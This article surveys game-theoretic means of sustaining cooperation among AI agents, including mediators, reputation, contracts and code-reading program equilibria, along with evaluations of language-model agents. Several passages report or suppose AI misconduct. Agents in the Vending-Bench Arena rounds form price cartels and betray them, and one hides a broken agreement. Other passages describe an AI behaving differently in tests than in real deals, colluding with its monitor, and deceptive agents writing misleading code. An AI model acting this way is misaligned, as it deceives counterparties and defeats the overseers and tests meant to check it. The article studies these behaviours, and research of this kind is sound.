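In groups of more than two, an agent can gain by staying out while the others cooperate, a problem that does not arise with two agents. Suppose three agents can each contribute 1 to a pot, which is doubled and shared equally among all three. If all three contribute, each gains 1. If only two contribute, the third gains 4/3 without contributing. A mediator that always contributes for any pair that joins therefore gives the third agent a reason to stay out.

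Ivanov and colleagues make the mediator contribute less often when some agents stay out of the group. If it contributes only 75% of the time on behalf of a pair, the outsider's expected gain falls from 4/3 to 1, so staying out is no longer better than joining. They trained the mediator to maximise its members' total reward, with two added conditions: members should not do worse than they would outside, and outsiders should not do better than they would inside. The table shows the average reward as a percentage of the maximum.

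| Number of agents | No mediator | Mediator without the conditions | Mediator with the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 65.2 | 89.1 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 82.7 |
| 25 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 81.7 |

A mediator designed to benefit the group achieved almost nothing in the larger groups until it also took account of free-riders. Longer commitments also helped. In a three-agent game with many steps, the mediator that took account of free-riders reached 48% of the maximum when agents could leave after every step, and 99% when they joined for ten steps at a time.

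A mediator needs careful design even if it punishes agents that don't delegate to it. McAleer, Lanier and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, tested a mediator that does this. It did well in random games with two players and two moves each, but worse as they added players or moves. In games with many moves, very few agents delegated to it.

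### Reputation systems

In a reputation system, agents meet a new partner each round but can see that partner's record. A defector then loses the cooperation of future partners, so cooperation can survive even if no two agents meet twice.

Suppose every agent follows the rule of defecting against anyone who has ever defected. An agent then gains by betraying a partner with a clean record only when δ is below 1/2, as with permanent retaliation. But when δ is above 1/2, an honest agent that meets a known cheat does better by breaking the rule and cooperating. If it defects, it gets 1 now, but the defection goes on its own record and it gets 1 in every later round, for a total of 1/(1−δ). If it cooperates, it gets 0 now but keeps its clean record and gets 2 in every later round, for a total of 2δ/(1−δ).

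So whenever a threatened punishment would be strong enough to deter cheats, honest agents would rather not carry it out, and a cheat that realizes this has little reason to expect punishment.

The remedy is to record whom each agent defected against. Under a rule known as standing, every agent starts out good and becomes bad only by defecting against a partner that was itself good. The honest agent stays good when it punishes a cheat, so it now gets 1 instead of 0 and loses nothing later. This makes its threat to punish credible.

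Such a record takes a lot of information, because an agent can't judge whether a defection was justified without knowing the victim's standing at the time. That standing depends on the victim's earlier partners and their standing, and so on back to the start. Tewolde and colleagues rely on this full history in their proof for the standing rule. With simpler records, they could prove only that cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, which can rest on threats that no agent would want to carry out.

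Cooperation that depends on news of defections can also end abruptly. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a model in which agents learn of defections through a social network. As conditions gradually worsen, the largest group that can sustain cooperation suddenly shrinks from all the agents to none.

### What the theorem promises

Tewolde and colleagues bring these results together in one theorem. If a one-shot game has an outcome that every player strictly prefers to one of its Nash equilibria, a contract or a mediator can achieve that outcome's payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Repeated play with the same partner and a reputation system with full records can each do the same if δ is high enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the equilibrium and mutual cooperation is the outcome both players prefer.

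The proof builds a rule for each case. Under the contract, every agent that plays its part in the preferred outcome collects a payment from each of the others, large enough to outweigh any gain from doing something else. If everyone complies, the payments cancel out. The mediator plays the preferred outcome if all the agents delegate to it, and otherwise plays the old equilibrium for those that did. Agents first propose and vote on designs for the contract or mediator, and in the proof they propose and approve only the design described here. With repetition or reputation, agents play the preferred outcome until one of them deviates, then punish that agent by returning to the old equilibrium.

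The theorem proves only that cooperation is possible. Universal defection is still an equilibrium under all of these rules, though it is more stable under some than under others. If the co-player defects on its own, an agent that delegates to a mediator earns 1, the same as if it had defected. It therefore has a reason to delegate if it sees any chance that the co-player will too. Similarly, an agent loses nothing by signing a contract that the other side rejects. In a reputation system where everyone defects, an agent that tries cooperating loses 1 immediately and may gain nothing in return. This may partly explain why reputation systems did worst in Tewolde and colleagues' own experiments.

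The theorem also doesn't guarantee fairness. It allows one agent to take almost the whole gain, provided that the others get slightly more than before. It protects only against agents that deviate one at a time. Rules that also withstand groups acting together are harder to find, and Ivanov and colleagues left them to future work because the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of agents.

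Finally, the proof assumes that every agent sees what all the others have done. Many of the opportunities for abuse arise when agents lack this information.

### Hidden defections and false accusations

If a defection is detected only with probability q, the expected penalty is q times the agreed penalty. To offset a gain of 1 from defecting, the agreed penalty must be at least 1/q, which is 2 when half of all defections go undetected and 10 when nine in ten do.

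In theory, a contract deters defection better than retaliation does when detection is poor. If only one defection in four is detected, permanent retaliation works only if δ is at least 0.8, whereas a penalty of 4 works even in a single round. But a fine, however large, deters only an agent that can pay it, so the other side should ask for a deposit before they start.

The greater danger is that one side knows q and the other does not. Suppose an agent accepts a penalty of 1.5 because it believes it will notice 80% of defections, while its co-player knows the true figure is 50%. The expected penalty is only 0.75, so the co-player defects and averages 2.25. The agent that trusted the contract averages 0.75, less than it could have secured by defecting. An agent that is unsure of q should therefore set a penalty large enough to deter defection at the lowest plausible q, or use a mediator. The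 mediator makes the move for each agent that delegates to it, so those agents cannot secretly defect.

Haupt and colleagues proved that when agents see only part of the situation, a richer choice of contracts still raises total welfare, though contracts no longer guarantee the best possible outcome.

High penalties make false accusations tempting. Suppose an arbitrator upholds 80% of true complaints and 20% of false ones. If complaining is free, each agent will complain after every round. Cooperating reduces an agent's chance of paying the penalty from 80% to 20%, so the penalty must be at least 1/0.6, or about 1.67, to deter defection. The contract with a penalty of 1.5 therefore fails.

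A charge for failed complaints, paid to the accused, deters false complaints if the arbitrator is better than chance. With a penalty of 2 and a charge of 0.5, a false complaint gains an average of 0.4 from the penalty and loses 0.4 to the charge, so a slightly higher charge makes lying unprofitable. A true complaint still gains 1.6 on average and loses only about 0.1.

Tewolde and colleagues observe that a reputation system relies on every other agent to judge a dispute correctly, even though none of them took part in it. An agent can therefore do serious harm by giving another a permanent bad mark. At δ = 0.8, the marked agent loses 4 points in expected future payoffs, whether or not it did anything wrong. Marks that lapse limit the damage. If partners shun an agent for only two rounds, it loses 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44, which is still more than the 1 it could gain by cheating. Ng and Shen's trading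 experiment suggests that public records help too, since lies did little harm when agents could check them.

### Forged and discarded identities

A record deters only an agent that has to keep it. If an agent can return under a new name and newcomers start with a good record, it can defect and collect 3 in every round, while honest agents collect 2.

One remedy is to charge a fee F for each new identity. An agent that cheats then expects to pay δF for its next identity, so cheating is no longer profitable once F reaches 1/δ, or 1.25 at δ = 0.8. Honest newcomers would also pay the fee, but only once, and they could then expect 10 points from cooperation instead of 5 from mutual defection. A refundable deposit would burden them less.

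Another reply is to attach the record to the principal. A firm can't change its name as easily as its agent can, and it would have a reason to supervise every copy it deploys. Firms can still set up shell companies, so this works best together with a fee or deposit.

An agent might also impersonate another that has a good reputation. Digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, make this difficult as long as the key stays secret. They do not stop one operator from running many properly registered agents. These agents could build good records by cooperating with one another, or outvote honest agents when a group chooses its contract or mediator. Charging a fee for each identity helps here too, as does giving little weight to dealings among newcomers.

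Contracts and mediators depend less on identity than reputation does. A deposit or a delegated move protects an agent within a single meeting, so it matters little whether its partner will still exist tomorrow.

### A dishonest mediator

Ivanov and colleagues assume that the mediator is benevolent. A corrupt one could collect both agents' decisions and then cooperate for one while defecting for the other. If it does this to the same victim with probability b, the victim's average payoff is 2(1−b), which is better than the 1 it would get by defecting as long as b is below 1/2.

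A selfish agent might therefore stay with a mediator that betrays it often. At b = 0.4, the victim averages 1.2 and the favoured partner 2.4. The mediator could instead betray neither agent and charge them a fee. Each agent would pay almost 1 to keep an arrangement that earns it 2, so a mediator without competitors could take nearly the whole benefit of cooperation.

The rules in *CoopEval* remove some of these opportunities. The agents propose the mediator's plan and vote on it, and everybody can read it. The mediator has to make the same move for every agent that delegates, so it cannot favour one over another. Agents can also still act for themselves, which limits what a mediator can take. Long commitments weaken this protection, although they made Ivanov and colleagues' honest mediator more effective.

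A mediator does not need to learn much about its clients. An agent tells the simplest kind of mediator only that it is joining. Ivanov and colleagues cite a proof by Monderer and Tennenholtz that this kind can support every equilibrium that a mediator receiving longer messages could. Bargaining over hidden price limits is harder because a mediator would need to know both limits to divide the surplus fairly, and it could pass them on.

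All of this assumes that the mediator follows its published plan. Someone has to check the program that actually runs, or hold a deposit that the mediator forfeits if its moves don't match the plan.

### Terms that one side does not understand

An agent can lose from a contract it signed freely. The instructions that Tewolde and colleagues gave their models include a sample contract under which an agent that cooperates pays its co-player 2, and an agent that defects receives 5 from its co-player. Suppose an agent signs this contract in a prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs and cooperates because it assumes that contracts protect cooperators. If its co-player defects, the agent ends up with −7 and the co-player with 10.

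Other traps are harder to see because the terms look even. Another sample contract pays 18 for cooperating and charges 3 for defecting, which looks like excellent protection because a lone defector pays its victim 21. Suppose one agent defects by mistake in 5% of rounds and the other never does. The careless agent then averages 1.00, no more than under mutual defection, while the careful one averages 2.95. Under the contract with a penalty of 1.5, both would average about 1.98. A reliable agent that knows its partner makes mistakes could therefore profit by proposing the harsher terms.

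Something similar may happen with real models. Tewolde and colleagues had six models play a public goods game with contracts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85, less than the 1 it would have received if every player had defected. Three of the other five models averaged more than the 1.5 that each player receives under full cooperation. The scores varied widely between repetitions, and Tewolde and colleagues attribute Claude's low score to it sometimes being "overly nice".

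An agent can guard against the simpler traps by working out its payoff for every combination of moves before it signs, including moves it might make by mistake. It should also check what its intended move guarantees. An agent that cooperates under the contract with a penalty of 1.5 gets at least 1.5 whatever the other agent does, but under the contract that rewards defection, a cooperating agent could lose 7. These checks are easy when each agent has two moves and much harder for a long commercial agreement, where a payment may depend on events that only the other side can predict. Standard contracts that many agents have already used would help with such agreements, and so would a penalty no larger than detection requires.

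## The case for letting agents read each other's decision rules

Agents need penalties for betrayal because they cannot see in advance what a co-player will do. An agent that could read its co-players' decision rules could cooperate with the co-players that will reciprocate, and defect against the rest, even if it meets each of them only once. People cannot read one another's decision rules, but others can read and run a software agent's code.

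In the AXRP podcast interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the researcher Caspar Oesterheld imagines a charity that uses an AI system to decide how much to give to other charities. The charity could publish the system's code so that the others could check how the system would respond to them. He adds that human institutions are already partly open in this way, since they have constitutions and announce policies such as never negotiating with terrorists.

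### Cooperating with an exact copy

Game theorists study this idea through program games. Each player submits a computer program instead of a move. Each program reads the other's code and then outputs a move. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing only their own program. Moshe Tennenholtz named the concept in 2004, twenty years after the first version of the idea.

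The simplest cooperative program compares the other player's code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 2 with the standard payoffs. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who deviated gets at most 1. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even in a single round, without a contract or a mediator.

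The weakness is that the programs must match exactly. If one programmer types an extra space, both programs defect. They also defect if one of them is written as "defect if the codes differ, otherwise cooperate", although the logic is the same. Two firms that develop their agents separately are unlikely to write identical code.

Copy-checking can also support very unequal terms. Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can produce any achievable payoffs that give each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it, which is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. Oesterheld told AXRP that he has mixed feelings about this result because it allows many bad outcomes. In one of his examples, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time, so with the standard payoffs they average 1.2 and 2.4. The first player accepts this because the second player's program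 defects against any program designed to get better terms. Reading the code protects the first player from surprises, but it can still end up in a deal where the second player gains seven times as much as it does, compared with the 1 each would get if both defected.

### Simulating the co-player

A program that responds to behaviour instead of exact wording would be less fragile. It could run the co-player's program and copy the resulting move. But if both programs do this, each simulation starts another and neither program finishes.

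*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a simple program that cooperates with a small probability ε without simulating its co-player. Otherwise, it simulates the co-player's response to it and copies that move. When two such programs meet, A may simulate B, the simulated B may simulate A, and so on, until one of the programs cooperates without simulating. Every earlier program in the chain then copies that move, so both players always cooperate. A chain contains (1−ε)/ε simulations on average, which is 19 at ε = 0.05 and 99 at ε = 0.01.

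Against a constant defector, the program cooperates only when it does not look. The defector therefore earns

3ε + (1−ε) = 1 + 2ε,

while the program earns 1 − ε. At ε = 0.05, these payoffs are 1.10 and 0.95. The program loses only ε compared with the 1 it could have secured by defecting, and the defector gets much less than the 2 it could have had by cooperating. If a co-player cooperates with probability c, it earns

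1 + 2ε + (1−2ε)c.

This rises with c as long as ε is below 1/2, so full cooperation is the best reply.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, since cooperating without simulating the other program is like tit for tat's opening move. Each simulated round leads to another with probability 1−ε, so requiring ε to be below 1/2 is like requiring a repeated game to continue with probability above 1/2. The repeated game that makes betrayal unprofitable takes place inside the programs, before either player makes a real move.

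The method becomes harder with three or more players. If each of three programs simulates both of the others, every simulation starts 2(1−ε) new ones on average. That is more than one when ε is below 1/2, so the process may never end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many rounds they simulate. Without a shared sequence, an agent that occasionally defects at random can sometimes escape punishment. The other two draw different random numbers in their simulations, so one may detect the defection when the other doesn't, and a punishment that requires both to act can fail.

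### Proving that the co-player will cooperate

A program can also search for a mathematical proof that its co-player will cooperate with it, then cooperate if it finds one and defect if it doesn't. Two copies of this program will cooperate with each other, even though each has to prove something about the other's search. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which states that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. Their code makes them cooperate if they find a proof of P, so the system can prove that P is true if it is provable. By the theorem, P is then provable, so both programs find the proof and cooperate. This still works when the programs search only for proofs up to some length, provided that the limit is high enough.

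Oesterheld (2022) showed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that programs based on proofs cooperate with programs based on simulation, so firms need not choose the same method. The copy-checking program cooperates with none of these programs. Proofs are harder to apply to language models than simulations, which only require running the model. Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network.

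An agent that can read its co-player's code is still easy to exploit if it trusts the co-player whenever it finds no evidence of betrayal. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) matched the program described above with its mirror image, which cooperates unless it can prove that the co-player will defect. They proved, and checked by computer, that the more trusting program always cooperates and its co-player always defects.

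### Revealing secrets on condition

Secrets can prevent a deal even if both sides would keep their promises. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this with two countries close to war over some territory. The first country proposes how to divide it, and the second can accept or fight. Only the second country knows whether its army is strong or weak.

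Suppose the territory is worth 100 and war would cost each side 10. The second country would win 70% of the time if it is strong and 30% if it is weak, so after costs it expects 60 from fighting if strong and 20 if weak. The first country thinks there is a one in four chance that its rival is strong. If the first country offers 60, it guarantees peace and keeps 40. If it offers 20, a weak rival accepts and the first country keeps 80, but a strong rival fights and the first country expects only 20, for an average of 65. It therefore offers 20, which leads to war if the rival is strong, even though peace would have saved the two countries 20 in total.

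The strong country could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover the weak point in its defences, and the other country could then launch a sneak attack there. If this attack would lower the strong country's payoff by 15, disclosure would leave it with 45 instead of the 60 it expects from war, so it keeps its secret and fights.

Di Giovanni and Clifton propose disclosing information only to a program that will use it in an agreed way. The strong country's program could first check that the other program would offer 70 and not exploit the weak point. If so, it reveals everything, and the countries get 70 and 30 instead of the 60 and 20 they expect from war. Di Giovanni and Clifton proved that such programs can achieve every efficient outcome that gives each side at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it without revealing their own private information.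 The proof assumes that an agent can withhold information but cannot forge it.

The same approach could help in the sale where the seller cannot tell whether the buyer's limit is 70 or 100, and so asks for 100, for an average gain of 20. Suppose the seller's program promises a price of 65 to a buyer that proves its limit is 70, and 96 to a buyer that proves its limit is 100. The seller can now sell to either buyer and gains 20.5 on average, while the buyer gains 5 or 4 instead of nothing. This would fail in ordinary negotiation, because a buyer with a limit of 100 would claim that it was 70. Conditional disclosure also allows fairer prices but does not ensure them, and in this example a buyer with the higher limit keeps only a tenth of the surplus.

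### When only one side is open

Reading code can make exploitation easier if only one agent can do it. Suppose a buyer's agent will pay up to 100, and a seller's agent that needs at least 60 has a copy of the buyer's program. The seller's agent can test prices on the copy until it finds the highest one the buyer's agent will accept. It then asks for that price and takes the whole surplus of 40.

One defence is conditional disclosure, in which an agent refuses to show its program to anyone who won't do the same. But the program may itself contain private information. Di Giovanni and Clifton suggest keeping that information separate from the code for the agent's strategy, so that the agent can show only the code. Alternatively, copies of both agents could inspect each other inside a secure box that lets out only what the agents have agreed to disclose.

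One-sided transparency harms an agent whose code reveals how far it would give way, but it can help an agent whose code shows a commitment. Suppose the buyer's program refuses any price above 62, whatever the seller does. A seller that reads this does best to accept 62, which leaves the buyer with 38 of the surplus of 40. Economists have long studied this advantage of committing first, and auctioneers use a version of it when they publish how they will choose a winner.

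### Races to commit first

If a visible commitment is valuable, each side has a reason to make one first. Suppose the buyer's agent commits to paying no more than 62 while the seller's agent commits to accepting no less than 98. They make no deal and both get nothing, although a price of 80 would have given them 20 each. Readable code strengthens the incentive to commit first because it makes commitments more credible. An agent in a hurry may commit before it knows what the other agent has done.

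*Boomerang*, a proposal for avoiding some of these races, adds a compulsory delay before commitments become binding. When the delay ends, each participant confirms or withdraws its commitment, and can base that choice on what the others have already decided. The buyer's agent could confirm its demand if the seller's agent had withdrawn its own, and withdraw it otherwise. Boomerang works only if agents follow the procedure and ignore commitments made outside it.

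Another approach is to give each program a fallback in case the agents' demands clash. *Safe Pareto Improvements* (2024) shows that, under certain assumptions about what agents believe, an agent loses nothing by using a program that guarantees it at least its worst efficient deal. If the only possible prices are 70 and 90, each side can secure a gain of 10 this way, even if both demand 30. But the agents may get no more than this minimum, and if any price from 60 to 100 is possible, each side's worst efficient deal gives it no gain.

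### Is this the program that is running?

An agent could show its co-player a cooperative program and run a different one. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players can always replace their program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the other player, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game. In the single-round prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection.

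Imperfect checks can still be enough. Suppose that an agent notices a swapped program with probability q and then defects. The cheat gets

3(1−q) + q = 3 − 2q,

which is no more than the 2 it could get by cooperating if q is at least 1/2. However, testing how a program behaves may not reveal a swap. Duclaux and colleagues note that a player can safely change its program's behaviour in any situation that the tests do not cover. An AI system that can tell a test from a real deal could cooperate in the first and defect in the second.

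Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, offer a stronger check. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) uses them to let a party commit to a set of rules and run them while keeping them hidden. Others can verify, without a mediator, that the rules have the promised properties and that the outcome follows from them. An agent could prove in the same way that its move came from the program it had committed to, without exposing its principal's price limit. This would not stop the agent from also acting through a second, undeclared agent.

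*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing source code may be impractical and that separately built commitments may be incompatible. Full transparency may not be necessary, though. When Duclaux and colleagues varied how much programs could learn about each other in the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency led to more cooperation. They regard this partly as a danger, because transparency could also help an AI system collude with the monitor that is supposed to report it.

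### Language models that read each other's code

Language models could make program games more practical, because they can interpret code without a simple rule written to recognise it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of each other's programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well models read such code and how they use it.

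The first test used 239 programs from a public library of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the explanatory comments removed. Language models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds with a co-player that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time when the programs' names were hidden, and 84% when random strings replaced nearly all the names in the code. Models did worse on programs that made random choices.

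That accuracy would be enough to support cooperation in a single round if the mistakes were random. Suppose an agent cooperates whenever it judges its co-player's program to be cooperative, and misjudges either kind of program with probability e. The co-player then averages 2(1−e) if it cooperates and 1 + 2e if it defects, so cooperating scores higher when e is below 1/4. But a dishonest author can look for code that misleads the reader more often than that. In an early tournament for programs that could read each other, many entries searched for particular words in their co-player's code. Oesterheld recalled on AXRP that the winner contained such words and defected anyway.

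In their second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had Kimi K2 agents write programs to play against each other. Each run had ten matches of ten rounds. Between matches, the agents could read the program their co-player had just used and write a new one. The programs also received each other's current code. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped.

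The deceptive agents tried hardest to exploit their co-players, and only they regularly wrote code meant to mislead, but they did not substantially outscore their opponents. The cooperative agents lost a moderate number of points to both the deceptive agents and the plain payoff maximisers. They relied heavily on countering what they had seen in their co-player's previous program.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the scores to simulate a population in which the more successful types spread, and found that readable code did not reliably favour cooperative agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but a population of deceptive agents was too. In the Coin Game, players collect coins on a grid and can gain one point by taking a coin that makes the other player lose two. The plain payoff maximisers took over in that game.

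The agents' programs also analysed the co-player's code most in the first match and much less afterwards, when they relied more on past behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma, they settled on simple variants of tit for tat. Tit for tat can protect an agent over ten rounds without any access to code, so we cannot tell from this experiment how much of the cooperation came from transparency. Comparing single-round matches with and without access to the co-player's code would isolate the effect of transparency.

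## Are today's language-model agents too trusting or too quick to defect?

An agent that trusts too easily needs protection from its co-players, while one that defects without provocation needs a reason to cooperate. Both mistakes lower the agent's own payoff. With the standard payoffs and δ = 0.8, a game lasts five rounds on average. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 against a constant defector, when it could have secured 5. An agent that always defects gets 7 against tit for tat, when it could have had 10.

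Newer language models seem to make different mistakes from older ones, and their behaviour depends heavily on whether they expect to meet the same co-player again.

### The forgiving models of a few years ago

Tests of older models suggested that some of them trusted too much. In *Nicer than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2025) had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play the prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds against opponents that defected at random, some much more often than others. The models tended not to defect first, and overall they cooperated at least as much as people typically do. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 seldom retaliated if the opponent defected in less than 30% of rounds. Llama 3 was uncooperative and exploitative unless its opponent always cooperated.

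These results are hard to interpret because the opponents played at random, so nothing an agent did could change their behaviour. If such an opponent defects in a share d of rounds, an agent earns 2(1 − d) a round by always cooperating and 3 − 2d by always defecting, which is 1 more for any d. Llama 3 therefore played more like a selfish player should. The experiment measured how much defection a model would tolerate, but it could not show whether the model's retaliation would have deterred an opponent that responded to it.

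A co-player could exploit this tolerance by deliberately defecting in every fourth round, which pays better than steady cooperation if the model never retaliates.

### When agents meet only once

More recent models behave very differently when they meet only once. As a baseline for their work on contracts and other rules, Tewolde and colleagues had six models play four games without them. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B, the older GPT-4o, and Gemini 3 Flash, which counted twice because it played both with and without reasoning before it answered. All except GPT-4o defected nearly every time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about 20% of the time in the fourth, where three players can contribute to a common pot.

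Cooperating lowered GPT-4o's payoff. On a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates, it averaged −0.13 across the four games, while the other models averaged between 0.09 and 0.14. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, an agent that cooperates half the time with a constant defector averages 0.5 before rescaling, while the defector averages 2. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population that shifted towards the higher-scoring models, cooperative agents such as GPT-4o died out and everyone's payoffs fell.

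GPT-4o was not exactly trusting, though. In some cases it worked out which move was dominant and then chose at random anyway to "stay unpredictable".

A player can defect out of greed or mistrust, and the trust game, one of the four games, helps to distinguish the two. The first player decides whether to invest, and the second decides at the same time whether to share the returns. If the first player invests and the second shares, both get 10. If the first invests and the second keeps everything, the first gets 0 and the second gets 20. If the first does not invest, the first gets 6 if the second chose to share and 4 if the second did not.

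A first player that expects the second to share with probability p earns 10p on average by investing and 4 + 2p by holding back, so it should invest if p is at least 1/2. Holding back is therefore a sign of mistrust. The second player always earns more by keeping the returns, so keeping them is a sign of greed. The recent models nearly always held back in the first role and kept the returns in the second, so their mistrust of one another was justified.

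The models' instructions explain much of this behaviour. Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points. Suppose instead that an agent valued each of its co-player's points at a fraction w of its own. With the standard payoffs, an agent that cooperates loses 1 point and gives its co-player 2, so it would prefer to cooperate if w were above 1/2. The instruction sets w to 0, so defection is the correct move. The baseline shows that recent models follow a selfish instruction competently, but not what they would do for a principal who asked for a fair deal.

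### Does reasoning make models less cooperative?

Some researchers have linked the decline in cooperation to the reasoning that many newer models do before they answer. Tewolde and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Li and Shirado and by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, which found that reasoning models cooperated less and were more inclined to free-ride on other players' contributions.

The baseline results suggest that reasoning is not the whole explanation. Gemini 3 Flash defected whether or not it reasoned first, and Qwen3-30B, which is not a reasoning model, also defected. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models, including those that do not reason, on text produced by reasoning models. Newer models may also be more exact in following the instruction to maximise their points. GPT-4o's tendency to identify the best move and then not make it would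 fit this explanation.

If the second explanation is right, the same models should cooperate when cooperation earns them more, as it often does in repeated play.

### When agents meet again

The models cooperated much more when they played the same co-player repeatedly. Tewolde and colleagues set δ at 0.8 and showed each agent the moves from the last three rounds. The table gives each model's average payoff across the four games, on the same scale, where 0 is universal defection and 1 is universal cooperation.

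| Model | Single meeting | Repeated play |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning** | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash, without reasoning** | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| **Qwen3-30B** | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| **GPT-4o** | −0.13 | 0.50 |

The margins of error in repeated play are 0.12 to 0.18, so the ranking of the models means little, but all of them did much better than in a single meeting. The models had the same selfish instruction in both settings. In repeated play, they often said they chose based on how their move would influence the co-player, which they hardly ever mentioned in a single meeting.

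This agrees with other evidence that models can reciprocate. Willis and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write strategies, which mostly resembled tit for tat. De Melo and colleagues tested newer reasoning models over 20 rounds and found that they responded mainly to their partner's strategy and reputation.

Some models are still too quick to defect. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round of two of the repeated games. One was the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each name a price from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower price, and if the prices differ, the player who named the lower one gets 2 extra while the other loses 2. Naming 4 against a player that names 5 earns 6 instead of 5.

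At δ = 0.8, taking that extra point can lose an agent many more points later. Two players that always name 5 expect 25 points each. An agent that starts with 4 gets 6 in the first round, but if its co-player then names 2 in every later round, the agent can get only 2 in each of those rounds. Its expected total is then 14, which is 11 points less than if both had always named 5.

It is less clear whether the models cooperate because they have calculated that it benefits them or because they have picked up a habit of reciprocating. Tewolde and colleagues varied δ between 0.7 and 0.9 in the prisoner's dilemma and found that it made little difference, as Pal and colleagues had also found in 2026. But with the standard payoffs, even a selfish player could cooperate whenever δ is at least 1/2, so testing lower values would be more informative. People seldom cooperated at δ = 0.1 in the experiment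 by Duffy and colleagues. A model that cooperated as readily at 0.1 as at 0.9 would be acting out of habit, and a selfish co-player could exploit it.

The models behaved differently when they met a new partner each round and could see its record. They defected 80 to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, as a reciprocator would be expected to. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet. This could mean that they were exploiting partners that seemed likely to cooperate. However, partners without a record existed only at the start, so the models may instead have become less cooperative as the game went on.

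### Price cartels in Vending-Bench Arena

Two-move games leave out most of what happens in business, where agents can make promises, lie and choose whom to deal with. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has built a simulation that allows all three. Each model gets $500 to set up a vending machine business and is scored on its balance after a simulated year. In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can write to one another. Their system prompt includes the instruction to do whatever it takes to maximise their balance.

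Sellers in this position face the same prisoner's dilemma over prices as the members of any cartel.

The best-known round was in July 2026, between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to the TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) quotes, Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15 and promised that they would all sell out at a profit within days. When the others agreed, Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14.

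Cutting the price by one cent reduces the profit on each bottle from 65 to 64 cents, so it pays off if it raises sales by more than 1.6%. The agreement also made the betrayal more profitable. If the rivals had charged $1.80 without the agreement, Sol would have made only 29 cents a bottle by undercutting them at $1.79. After persuading them to raise their prices, it could undercut them and make 64 cents.

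Sol's betrayal attracted the most attention, but Opus 5 broke agreements much more often. Andon Labs counted 11 broken agreements for Opus 5, two for Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to the Japanese site TechFeed, which relayed the same TechCrunch report. Opus 5 abandoned one agreement with Kimi K3 and did not tell it for a week, while both of its rivals were undercutting it. Opus 5 also set up a wholesale business without being told to, and offered its rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

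Kimi K3, the most loyal agent, finished with about $3,200, compared with about $7,400 for Sol and $7,000 for Opus 5. Its trust may have reduced its earnings, or it may simply have been worse at running the business. The number of broken agreements is also hard to interpret without knowing how many each model made, because an agent that breaks 11 agreements out of 12 is much less reliable than one that breaks 11 out of 100.

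Opus 5 averaged $11,182 when it ran a vending machine alone, according to the leaderboard of Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. But TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes that figure as its result in a competitive market.

Other rounds in 2026 had quite different results:

| Round | Models | Price agreements |
|---|---|---|
| **June** | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Only Fable 5 proposed them; Opus 4.8 accepted some |
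| **July** | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | The models made and broke several |
| **September** | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None |

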